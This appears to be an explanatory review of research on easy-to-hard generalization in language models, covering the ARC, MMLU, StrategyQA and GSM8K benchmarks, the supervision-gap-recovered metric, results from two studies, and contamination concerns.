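# Easy-to-hard generalization of language models on question answering and exam benchmarks

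## The question, the benchmarks and how transfer is measured

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model answers hard test questions after supervision with easy questions only. Supervision here means any use of questions with known answers to steer the model, whether by putting solved examples into the prompt, fitting a small classifier to the model's internal activations, or updating its weights. Much of the research uses exam and quiz questions because they come with an answer key and often with a grade level or a count of reasoning steps. The findings conflict. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard ones, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that transfer declines as the difficulty gap between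 training and test questions grows.

Researchers study easy-to-hard generalization because labels for hard questions are expensive and often wrong. Almost any adult can mark a third-grade science question, but few people can mark a graduate physics problem, and they take longer over it. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that even PhD holders and PhD students err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems. Labelling errors also affect Humanity's Last Exam, a recent set of 2,500 expert-level questions for testing the strongest models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked it in *HLE-Verified*; 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 needed corrections to their wording, worked solutions or final answers, and 689 stayed unresolved. The company FutureHouse had earlier judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading. According to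 The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. If a model supervised with easy questions did nearly as well on hard questions as one supervised with hard questions, developers could skip much of this labelling.

To score a model on hard questions, researchers need trustworthy answers to them, but the situation they want to study is one where those answers are missing. They therefore simulate the shortage by taking questions whose answers people already know and withholding the hard ones during training. Hase and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as open scientific problems.

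### Four benchmarks

In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected the 7,787 multiple-choice questions of ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, from standardized school science tests for grades 3 to 9. A typical question is which property of air a barometer measures, with speed, pressure, humidity and temperature as the options. Many questions are labeled with the grade the examiners intended, and some versions of the data add an expert's difficulty rating and a rating of the cognitive skill required, on a scale from remembering to evaluating.

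MMLU includes more advanced questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students gathered by hand from practice exams and other free sources. Its science and mathematics subset is useful for easy-to-hard experiments because five subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science) appear at both high-school and college level. Hase and colleagues used 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions from this subset. One high-school mathematics question asks how often three lights blink together in seven minutes if they start together and blink every two, three and five seconds. They coincide every 30 seconds, so the answer is 15, including the start. A college question asks which of three statements about a real 2 × 2 matrix *A* always hold. Only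 the statement that the determinant of *A*² is nonnegative does, and the student needs a counterexample for each of the other two.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts re-check 100 questions per subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Their counts for the ten subjects in the subset add up to 10 flawed questions out of 500 at high-school level and 31 out of 500 at college level. Of those 31, 25 are in college chemistry, where some of the errors came from careless parsing of the source documents. Outside chemistry, the college questions are, if anything, slightly cleaner. The hard half of this benchmark is therefore not especially badly labelled, and a model trained on it gets better hard data than a developer could count on in practice.

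*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that do not state the reasoning steps needed to answer them. "Would a monocle be appropriate for a cyclop?" needs two facts, that a cyclops has one eye and that a monocle serves one eye at a time. "Can one spot helium?" comes with four facts, that helium is a gas and that it has no smell, no taste and no colour. The number of facts is the usual difficulty measure for this benchmark, but it is a rough one, since the helium count includes smell and taste, which have no bearing on whether anyone can see the gas.

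GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems with written solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) commissioned it from human writers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The model has to produce the number itself, without answer options. In an easy problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Three steps (4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96, 96 / 16 = 6) give six cookies each. A harder problem takes six steps. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, of whom three drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The published solution gives 11 sodas left over, but the right answer is 14, because the party drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and the solution adds a stray 3 to that sum. Cobbe and colleagues print this problem as a sample of their data and estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain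 serious errors. That estimate was probably too low, because Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, later discarded 26 of 300 GSM8K problems as badly written.

Experimenters choose where to divide easy questions from hard ones. Hase and colleagues used the divisions below, which serve as a reference point for the other studies.

| Benchmark | Difficulty measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
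|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating (1–3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill (1–5) | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| MMLU science subset | Level of the course | High school | none | College |
| StrategyQA | Facts to combine | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| GSM8K | Steps in the solution | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–11 |

### Three ways of supervising a model

Suppose the test question is the matrix problem and the only labelled questions come from high school. Without any supervision, a researcher can already get an answer out of the model. In the set-up of Hase and colleagues, the prompt holds the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", followed by one of the options. The researcher runs the model four times, once with each option in the final slot, and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. (Hendrycks and colleagues used a shortcut: they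 stopped the prompt after "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.)

In-context learning uses demonstrations, which are solved examples in the prompt. The researcher draws ten high-school questions at random, writes each one out with its correct answer, and puts the matrix problem at the end. Scoring is the same as before. The model's weights do not change, so any help from the examples lasts only while they are in the prompt. Hase and colleagues used ten demonstrations for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two benchmarks because they saw diminishing returns beyond that.

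A linear probe also leaves the weights alone, but it bypasses the model's own choice of answer. The researcher feeds the model a labelled high-school question together with one of its options and records the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, at the last token of the option. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Doing this for all four options gives four vectors *z*₁ to *z*₄. The probe is a single vector of weights *w*, and the score of option *j* is the weighted sum *w*ᵀ*z*ⱼ. Training adjusts *w* to minimise the cross-entropy loss

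$$-\log \frac{e^{w^{T} z_{c}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{w^{T} z_{j}}}$$

where *c* is the correct option; the loss is small when the correct option scores well above the rest. For the matrix problem the researcher computes four new vectors, applies the same *w* and takes the highest score. For Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, Hase and colleagues joined the activations of a middle layer and the last layer into vectors of 16,384 numbers. They had only 160 training questions, so they added a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from simply memorising them.

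In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researcher gives the model the labelled high-school questions in batches, measures the probability it assigns to the correct answers, and adjusts its weights slightly to raise that probability. Updating all 70 billion weights takes a lot of memory, so Hase and colleagues used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed in compressed form and trains only small added matrices. Each adapted layer computes with *W* plus a multiple of *BA*, where *W* is the original weight matrix and *B* and *A* are thin matrices, here of rank 16. Three passes through 160 questions in batches of 50 came to about twelve updates. The researcher then gives the fine-tuned model the matrix problem with no examples in the prompt.

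For GSM8K and most of the StrategyQA runs, the training examples include written reasoning as well as the answer. The model writes out its own reasoning before answering, and the experimenter checks whether the final answer matches the key.

### The supervision gap recovered

If an easy-trained model gets 58% of hard questions right, that score alone doesn't show whether it learned a lot from the easy questions or nothing at all. The score has to be compared with two others on the same hard questions. The zero-shot baseline is the model's accuracy with no examples and no training on the task. The hard-trained comparison is the same model's accuracy after supervision with the same amount of correctly labelled hard data. Matching the amount of data limits the size of the training set when hard questions are scarce. Hase and colleagues had 603 college questions in all, so they limited training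 with probes and QLoRA to 160 questions to leave enough hard ones for the test.

From the three scores they compute the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy-trained} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{hard-trained} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

For example, if a model scores 50% zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, then easy training added eight points and hard training added ten, so the SGR is 8 / 10 = 80%. An SGR of 100% means that easy questions helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means that they did not help. The SGR can also be above 100%, if easy training beats hard training, or below 0%, if easy training makes the model worse.

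The SGR is unstable when hard training improves little on the zero-shot score, because that improvement is its denominator. In the example, one more point for the easy-trained model moves the SGR from 80% to 90%. If hard training gains only two points, with scores of 50% zero-shot, 51% easy-trained and 52% hard-trained, the SGR is 50%, but one more point for the easy-trained model makes it 100% and one point less makes it 0%. If the hard-trained score then drops by two points, the denominator is zero and the SGR is undefined. Shifts of this size are common. On a test of 600 questions, one point is six questions, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about two points. Testing all the models on the same questions cancels some of this noise, but far from all of it. For StrategyQA, which has 427 hard test questions, Hase and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 93 percentage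 points around their SGR.

A low baseline also distorts the ratio. If the easy-trained and hard-trained scores stay at 58% and 60% but the zero-shot score drops from 50% to 20%, the SGR rises from 80% to 95%, although neither trained model has changed. This matters on GSM8K, where Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of the problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight demonstrations of mixed difficulty. With a baseline that low, any useful set of examples will appear to recover most of the gap. The accuracies should therefore always be reported with the SGR.

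The denominator, which is the gap to be recovered, is also very small for the best current models. Vendrow and colleagues put frontier models at about 95% on GSM8K and above 90% on MMLU by early 2025. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little to gain from any kind of supervision, and some of its remaining errors are due to mistakes in the answer key. These four benchmarks can still separate easy from hard supervision for older or smaller models.

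### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Measuring easy-to-hard generalization requires a way to tell easy questions from hard ones. Human difficulty measures are based on people or on the question itself, such as school grade, expert rating or number of reasoning steps. Model-based measures are based on how models answer or learn the question. For example, Hase and colleagues averaged the probability that several models of about seven billion parameters gave to the correct answer, usually after training on 5 to 900 examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* uses item response theory (IRT), which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of right and wrong answers.

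The two kinds of measure can disagree badly. Clark and colleagues divided ARC into Easy and Challenge parts using two simple programs, not the age of the pupils. One program searched web text for a sentence matching the question and an option, and the other picked the option whose words most often appear near those of the question. Questions that both programs got wrong went into Challenge. The barometer question landed in Easy, while a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (its luster) landed in Challenge. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge part and 41.2% of the Easy part. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, which scored 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics. Both figures are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the reversal may be partly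 noise, but the scores show no sign of following the order in which people learn the subject.

The labelling problem depends on how hard questions are for humans, because people have to supply the answers. A question that is hard for models may take any teacher only seconds to mark, in which case labels for it are not scarce.

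## Direct comparisons of easy and hard supervision on graded questions

The most direct test of easy-to-hard generalization is to supervise the same model with either easy or hard data and compare the results on the same hard questions. Hase and colleagues did this on all four benchmarks. Their models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. Most of the results are for the base version of Llama-2-70b, which Meta trained only to continue text. Some tests also cover two smaller Llama-2 models, the chat version of Llama-2-70b, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B.

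### How the comparison works

For each difficulty measure, the researchers drew supervision questions at random from either the easy or the hard group, using the cutoffs in the table above, and tested the model on the remaining hard questions. The model got eight or ten demonstrations, or 160 training questions for probes and QLoRA. Chance can skew the results of a random draw of ten questions, so they repeated each experiment with five draws and averaged the results.

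They also tried three measures that need no human rating: the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, and the probability that smaller models assign to the correct answer. They set the cutoffs for these at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Llama-2-70b did worse on harder questions by every measure except answer length on MMLU, so nearly all of the measures capture some kind of difficulty. But they correlate only weakly, so a question that is hard by one measure is often not hard by another.

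One of the paper's examples comes from college computer science. Six assignments, beginning with A := B + C and B := A − B, each take one unit of time, and the question is how few units they need if any number of processors can work at once. The answer is three, because the first assignment has to run alone, the next three can run together, and so can the last two. With no examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b gave its highest probability, 32.3%, to the option "1". After four high-school computer science questions with their answers, it answered correctly, giving 27.1% to the correct option and 26.7% to the next most likely one.

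Hase and colleagues used a block bootstrap to put intervals around the SGR, estimating how much it would vary with other test questions and other training draws. Each experiment yields a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test question and a column for each of the five training draws. The bootstrap picks rows and columns at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the SGR from the new grid. The spread of the results over 100,000 rounds gives the interval. Each round uses the same test questions for the zero-shot, easy-trained and hard-trained scores, because a batch of unusually simple questions would raise all three. With only five training draws, the bootstrap can give only a rough idea of how much the choice of training questions matters.

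### Results with demonstrations

With demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 72% and 100% of the supervision gap on hard questions. The table shows accuracies on hard test questions, with 95% intervals in percentage points after the ± sign.

| Benchmark and difficulty measure | Easy demonstrations | Hard demonstrations | SGR, hard test questions | SGR, all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
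| ARC, school grade | 89.7% | 89.9% | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC, expert rating | 88.2% | 88.3% | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 85.9% | 85.9% | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU, level of the course | 53.5% | 53.6% | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA, facts to combine | 66.2% | 68.3% | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K, steps in the solution | 23.7% | 28.2% | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

The ARC result for school grade is the most precise. The zero-shot score on eighth-grade questions was 83.1%, according to slides by Hase and colleagues, so hard demonstrations added 6.8 points and easy ones 6.6. Those 6.8 points are about 108 of the 1,588 test questions, which is enough for a narrow interval. However, the model answers five out of six of these questions correctly without demonstrations, so they are hardly difficult for it. Any science teacher can also label them, so the study's firmest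 evidence comes from questions whose labels are easy to get.

College questions from MMLU come closer to the real problem, but the evidence is weaker. Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% zero-shot, so the gap is 5.3 points, or 32 of 603 questions, and the interval for the SGR runs from 38% to 156%. The estimates for the smaller Llama-2 models are about 110% (7 billion parameters) and 75% (13 billion), but they rest on even smaller gaps of 4.2 and 1.6 points. The interval for GSM8K runs from 19% to 139%. StrategyQA is the only benchmark whose interval includes zero (−21% to 165%), so the results on its 427 hard questions are consistent with easy demonstrations making no difference.

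Hase and colleagues describe these results as statistically significant, but their p-values are for a difference from zero. A low value is evidence that easy demonstrations help, not that they help nearly as much as hard ones. StrategyQA misses the usual 5% threshold even on this test (p = 0.079). Showing that easy supervision is at least 70% as good as hard supervision requires the whole interval to lie above 70%. On hard questions, only ARC by school grade and ARC by cognitive skill meet that standard, with lower limits of 86% and 80%.

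The intervals are narrower when the test also includes easy and medium questions, with lower limits of 88% or more for ARC, 73% for MMLU, 59% for GSM8K and 55% for StrategyQA. But hard questions make up only 35% of the MMLU test set, 19% of StrategyQA's and 16% of GSM8K's. A high SGR on such a test mostly means that easy demonstrations help with easy and medium questions, which is expected.

Adding test questions also does little to reduce the noise from the choice of demonstrations. The full GSM8K test has 2,065 problems, and demonstrations raise the score by about 40 points. With numbers that large, the choice of test problems should move the SGR by less than ten points either way, yet the interval is ±39. Most of that must come from which eight examples were in the prompt. A repeat of the experiment would therefore learn more by drawing new sets of examples than by adding test problems.

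### Difficulty by length and by model performance

The accuracies for the other difficulty measures mostly give lower SGRs, again with demonstrations and hard test questions. "Small models" means the model-based measure, in which small models answer either zero-shot or after some training.

| Benchmark and difficulty measure | Zero-shot | Easy demonstrations | Hard demonstrations | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
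| ARC, question length | 82.7% | 87.3% | 89.6% | 67% |
| ARC, answer length | 85.4% | 89.9% | 91.7% | 71% |
| ARC, small models zero-shot | 71.9% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 81% |
| ARC, small models with probes | 68.9% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 79% |
| ARC, small models with QLoRA | 65.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 84% |
| MMLU, question length | 45.1% | 49.3% | 51.2% | 69% |
| MMLU, answer length | 59.7% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 72% |
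| MMLU, small models zero-shot | 37.4% | 48.1% | 46.6% | 116% |
| StrategyQA, question length | 60.7% | 64.2% | 68.8% | 43% |
| StrategyQA, small models zero-shot | 26.9% | 66.6% | 83.6% | 70% |

The ARC comparisons use the same benchmark, model and method as before and differ only in how they define "hard". Easy demonstrations were at most 0.2 points behind hard ones when difficulty was based on human ratings, and 1.8 to 2.7 points behind when it was based on length or small models. The gap was probably smaller with human ratings because school grade is a poor measure of how hard a question is for Llama-2-70b. Its zero-shot score was 88.9% on questions for grades 3 to 5 and 83.1% on those for grade 8, so the easy and hard demonstrations were not very different in difficulty for the model. The questions that are hard for small models are also hard for Llama-2-70b, and there the difficulty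 of the demonstrations matters somewhat more. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* defines difficulty by model performance alone, which may explain part of its disagreement with Hase and colleagues.

The 17-point shortfall on StrategyQA is much larger than the others, but it may have little to do with difficulty. Guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so a zero-shot score of 26.9% means that the measure selected questions on which models lean towards the wrong answer. If small models tend to answer "no", for example, most questions rated hard will have the answer "yes". Hard demonstrations would then mostly end in "yes" and push the model towards the right answer without teaching it anything about the subject. Similarly, Hase and colleagues did not use answer length as a difficulty measure for StrategyQA because it would have separated the "no" questions from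 the "yes" questions.

### Demonstrations, probes and fine-tuning

The supervision method also affects the SGR, particularly outside ARC. The next table gives the SGR on hard test questions for each method. The figures for demonstrations differ by up to one point from the bootstrap estimates above. Probes can't be used on GSM8K because it has no answer options for them to score.

| Benchmark and difficulty measure | Demonstrations | Linear probe | QLoRA |
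|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 97% | 110% | 114% |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 121% | 108% |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 100% | 98% | 114% |
| MMLU, level of the course | 98% | 69% | 74% |
| StrategyQA, facts to combine | 72% | 61% | 69% |
| GSM8K, steps in the solution | 80% | – | 50% |

On ARC, training on easy questions gave slightly better results than training on hard ones in five of the six comparisons with probes and QLoRA. On MMLU, it recovered only about 70% of the gap. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a blog post for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) wrote that the model does equally well on college questions whether it is trained on high-school or college questions, with any of the three methods. The figures in the table support this for demonstrations but not for probes or QLoRA.

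They don't clearly refute it either, because probes and QLoRA raised accuracy on MMLU so little that there was hardly a gap to recover. Over the whole MMLU subset, Llama-2-70b scored 51.0% zero-shot and 56.8% with ten demonstrations of mixed difficulty. A probe trained on 160 mixed questions reached 53.0%, and QLoRA reached 52.8%. (The paper's summary table lists the zero-shot score as 48.3%, which is for college questions alone.) If the gap is also only about two points on college questions, the SGR for both methods is very unstable, because it is calculated by dividing by that gap. Hase and colleagues also chose the settings for both methods in trials on ARC with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, so they may suit ARC better than the other benchmarks.

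Assuming equal numbers of correctly labelled questions favours hard data, which may cost more to label and contain more errors. In simulations with linear probes, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions gave better hard-test scores more often than not when hard questions cost twice as much to label. On MMLU, easy questions also gave better hard-test scores when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

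### The weak baseline on GSM8K

After seeing only demonstrations with two or three steps, Llama-2-70b solved a problem that the paper counts as eight steps. The task was to find the yearly cost of a driver who charges $2 a mile for a daily round trip of 60 miles, five days a week for 50 weeks, and gets a monthly bonus of $150. The answer is $31,800. Across the 333 hard test problems, though, accuracy was 23.7% with these easy demonstrations and 28.2% with hard ones. Demonstrations with four or five steps were hardly better than easy ones, at 24.7%.

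The SGR is still about 80% because the zero-shot accuracy on hard problems is so low, roughly 6% when calculated from the SGR and the two accuracies. For this baseline, Hase and colleagues used a prompt with no worked example, only a template with placeholders such as "[step one]", the phrase "Let's think step by step", and then the problem. A base model has no training in following such instructions, and the grading program accepts only answers that exactly match the key.

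The scores on easy problems suggest that the low zero-shot scores were due to the prompt rather than the model's arithmetic. The model scored 4.4% on easy problems zero-shot, no better than on hard ones, but 68.3% with easy demonstrations. A model that can solve two thirds of the easy problems should get more than 4% of them right without examples. Most likely it often strayed from the template or never produced a final answer that the marking program could recognise. Demonstrations of any difficulty would fix that, but the SGR counts the improvement as an effect of easy supervision.

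If a better prompt had raised the zero-shot score on hard problems to 15%, the SGR would be 66% with the same two trained scores. At 20%, it would be 45%. The loss from using easy demonstrations would be 4.5 points in either case, which is more informative than the SGR for someone deciding whether to pay for hard demonstrations.

Hase and colleagues point out that easy and hard demonstrations do equally well over all GSM8K problems, at 45.8% and 45.4%. Easy demonstrations make up for their deficit on hard problems by doing better on the rest, which are 84% of the test. Both scores are more than ten points below the 56.2% that Llama-2-70b reached with eight demonstrations of mixed difficulty. Perhaps a range of solution lengths helps more than short or long solutions alone, or the runs differed in some other way. If the advantage is real, mixed demonstrations are a better comparison for this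 benchmark than hard ones. Measured against mixed demonstrations, easy ones recover about 80% of the gap on all problems, rather than 98%.

With QLoRA, the shortfall is visible even in the SGR, which is 50%. Fine-tuning on 160 hard problems improved the score on hard problems twice as much as fine-tuning on 160 easy ones, from the same low baseline. This may be because a model fine-tuned on short solutions learns to stop after two or three steps.

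StrategyQA has a milder version of the baseline problem. The zero-shot model answers yes or no directly, while the demonstrations include written reasoning, so the gain combines the effects of supervision and of reasoning before answering. With eight mixed demonstrations, Llama-2-70b scored 70.0% over all StrategyQA questions when it answered directly and 72.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 62.4% zero-shot. Reasoning therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the 10.5-point gain.

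### From third grade to college

To test a larger difficulty gap than the one between high-school and college courses, Hase and colleagues took demonstrations from ARC's third-grade and eighth-grade questions and tested the models on college questions from MMLU. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B had the following accuracies.

| Source of the demonstrations | Llama-2-70b | Mixtral-8x7B |
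|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| Third grade (ARC) | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Eighth grade (ARC) | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| High school (MMLU) | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| College (MMLU) | 53.6% | 55.2% |

For Llama-2-70b, the SGR is 57% with third-grade questions, 74% with eighth-grade questions and 98% with high-school questions. For Mixtral, it is 64%, 80% and 102%. Mixtral's accuracy is 48.6% zero-shot, 52.8% with third-grade questions and 55.2% with hard questions, so third-grade questions miss about a third of the possible gain. The paper's opening bar chart leaves out the zero-shot score, which makes the third-grade result look almost as good as the hard one.

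The decline with distance is less certain than it appears in the table. For Llama-2-70b, the 0.9-point gap between third-grade and eighth-grade demonstrations amounts to five or six questions out of 603. Two of the four models, the chat version of Llama-2-70b and Qwen-72B, show hardly any decline, with third-grade demonstrations coming within a point of college ones. The benchmark also changes between eighth grade and high school. ARC has only science questions, while the college test includes mathematics and computer science, and the two benchmarks differ in their sources and wording. More than half of the drop between high-school and third-grade demonstrations occurs at this step in both models, and some of it may be unrelated to difficulty.

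There is better evidence that third-grade questions help at all. They raised the college score by at least three points in each of the four models, although they came from another benchmark and cannot have taught the models any college mathematics. Hase concluded that scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people struggle to judge, may be easier than researchers had thought. That conclusion goes well beyond these results. The best score on the college test was 55%, so even the best model was not reliable on hard questions.

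### Test questions in the training data

The models' training data includes huge amounts of web text, and Hase and colleagues could not check whether it contained the test questions, which are public. If a model has already seen the hard questions with their answers, a few demonstrations of any difficulty may be enough to make it recall the answers. Easy and hard supervision would then give the same score, and the SGR would be near 100% without any generalization from easy to hard.

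Qwen-72B's results on StrategyQA fit this description. Hase and colleagues compared three models on hard questions, using four demonstrations and written reasoning, and reported these scores.

| Model | Zero-shot | Easy demonstrations | Hard demonstrations | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 60.9% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 77% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.8% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 79% |
| Qwen-72B | 55.7% | 85.1% | 84.9% | 101% |

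Qwen-72B had the lowest zero-shot score of the three models but gained 29 points from four examples, while the other two gained four to six. Hase and colleagues suspect that its training data included StrategyQA questions with written reasoning. Its low zero-shot score is consistent with this, since a model may recall a solution only when the prompt leads it to write one out. The model with the strongest sign of contamination therefore has the best SGR, and the SGR alone would not have raised suspicion.

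Llama-2-70b cannot have memorised most of the hard questions, because it scored only 54% on college MMLU and 28% on hard GSM8K problems. A small amount of memorisation could still matter, because the SGR depends on few answers. The entire gap on MMLU is 32 questions, so if the model had seen a dozen of those before, the true SGR could be quite different from 97%.

In their slides, Hase and colleagues explain that they want to bring out knowledge a model may already have, not teach it something new, so some overlap with the training data is part of the design. A physics textbook in the training data would not undermine their result, but a copy of the test with its answer key would. To rule that out, they recommend repeating the experiment with private questions or questions written after the training data was collected.

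## Training on one difficulty level and testing on all the others

Hase and colleagues divided their questions into two or three levels, too few to show how transfer changes as the difficulty gap grows. Researchers can instead sort a benchmark into many levels, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each, and test every copy on all the other levels. The largest study of this kind is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which Yeganeh Kordi and four colleagues at Brown and Harvard released in November 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They found that a model fine-tuned on one level improves mainly on neighbouring levels and can get worse on distant ones.

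### Difficulty from right and wrong answers

Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty with item response theory (IRT), which examiners use for tests such as the SAT and the GRE. Having people answer every question in a large benchmark is impractical, so researchers use language models as the test takers. *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) calls them an "artificial crowd".

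The simplest version of IRT is the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter model because each question has only one number, its difficulty *β*. Each test taker has an ability *θ*, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A language model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. For a stronger model with ability 2, the chances are 88%, 73% and 27%.

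A program estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, searching for the values that best explain the table of right and wrong answers. If all the models had ability 0, a question that 80% of them answered correctly would get a difficulty of −ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about −1.4, and one that only 20% answered correctly would get +1.4. Real models differ in ability, so the difficulties also depend on the ability estimates. If every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong. Kordi and colleagues used only the ranking, so error rates would have given them practically the same levels.

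More elaborate versions of IRT add up to three more numbers for each question:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, and *d* is a ceiling, the chance that an extremely able model gets it right. The Rasch model fixes these at 1, 0 and 1. Kordi and colleagues tried the other versions and got strange results. The version that estimates all three along with difficulty placed questions that no model had answered correctly in the middle of the difficulty scale, because a ceiling of zero explains the failures just as well as a high difficulty does. The Rasch model puts such questions at the hard end, even if the answer key is wrong, because difficulty is the only property of a question that it estimates.

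Kordi and colleagues collected the answers for six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which published results for each question. They divided each benchmark into ten equal-sized bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest).

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science, Challenge part only | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
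| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 | 76 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks that earlier models found hard | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 |

When Kordi and colleagues re-estimated the difficulty of the questions using a random quarter of the models, they got almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. This check is weaker than it looks, because many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few base models, and a random quarter contains the same families in roughly the same proportions. For another IRT analysis, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that no two had closely matching patterns of right and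 wrong answers. A better check of Kordi and colleagues' ranking used two models from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family, which were not included in the estimate. Their accuracy also fell from the easy bins to the hard ones.

### Gains and losses across the grid

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family. In each run, they updated all the weights of one model in five passes through a single bin, then tested it on the other nine. For each test bin, they subtracted the original model's zero-shot accuracy from the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The results form a grid with a row for each training bin and a column for each test bin. The ten diagonal cells are blank because the model would be tested on the same questions it had trained on.

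Most of the gains came when the training and test bins were close in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but its scores fell quickly from bin 5 upwards. When the training and test bins were far apart, scores on several benchmarks dropped below zero-shot, so the model would have done better without fine-tuning. Training on hard bins caused the same problem on easy bins. The smaller models showed similar patterns.

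ARC and GSM8K do not fit this description well. On ARC, training produced almost no gain anywhere in the grid. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while the Llama models showed no transfer for most bins. One possible reason for the Qwen gains is that the test cut off every answer after 256 tokens. If the untrained models often wrote longer solutions, they would have lost points for not reaching the final number, and training on GSM8K's short solutions of any difficulty would have fixed this.

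The MATH results show that fine-tuning can lower scores for reasons other than the difficulty gap. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own answers or solutions, every model fell well below its zero-shot score. They therefore had Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B write many solutions to each problem and used the correct ones for training. These solutions were in a style more familiar to the models, but problems that neither model solved kept their original solutions. Such problems are presumably most common in the hardest bins, so the MATH grid mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of solution style.

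Random error is also large in some of the grids. With 117 questions in an ARC bin, one question changes accuracy by almost a point, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The standard error is 5.7 points for MuSR but only 1.4 for MMLU-Pro. Comparing a model with itself on the same questions removes part of this error. However, Kordi and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results don't show how much accuracy would change in a second run. They left two other benchmarks out of the main results because bins of fewer than 55 questions produced no clear learning, and the MuSR bins are not much bigger. The decline with distance is therefore most credible on MMLU-Pro, and single cells in the ARC and MuSR grids are weak evidence.

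### Questions that are hard for models and easy for people

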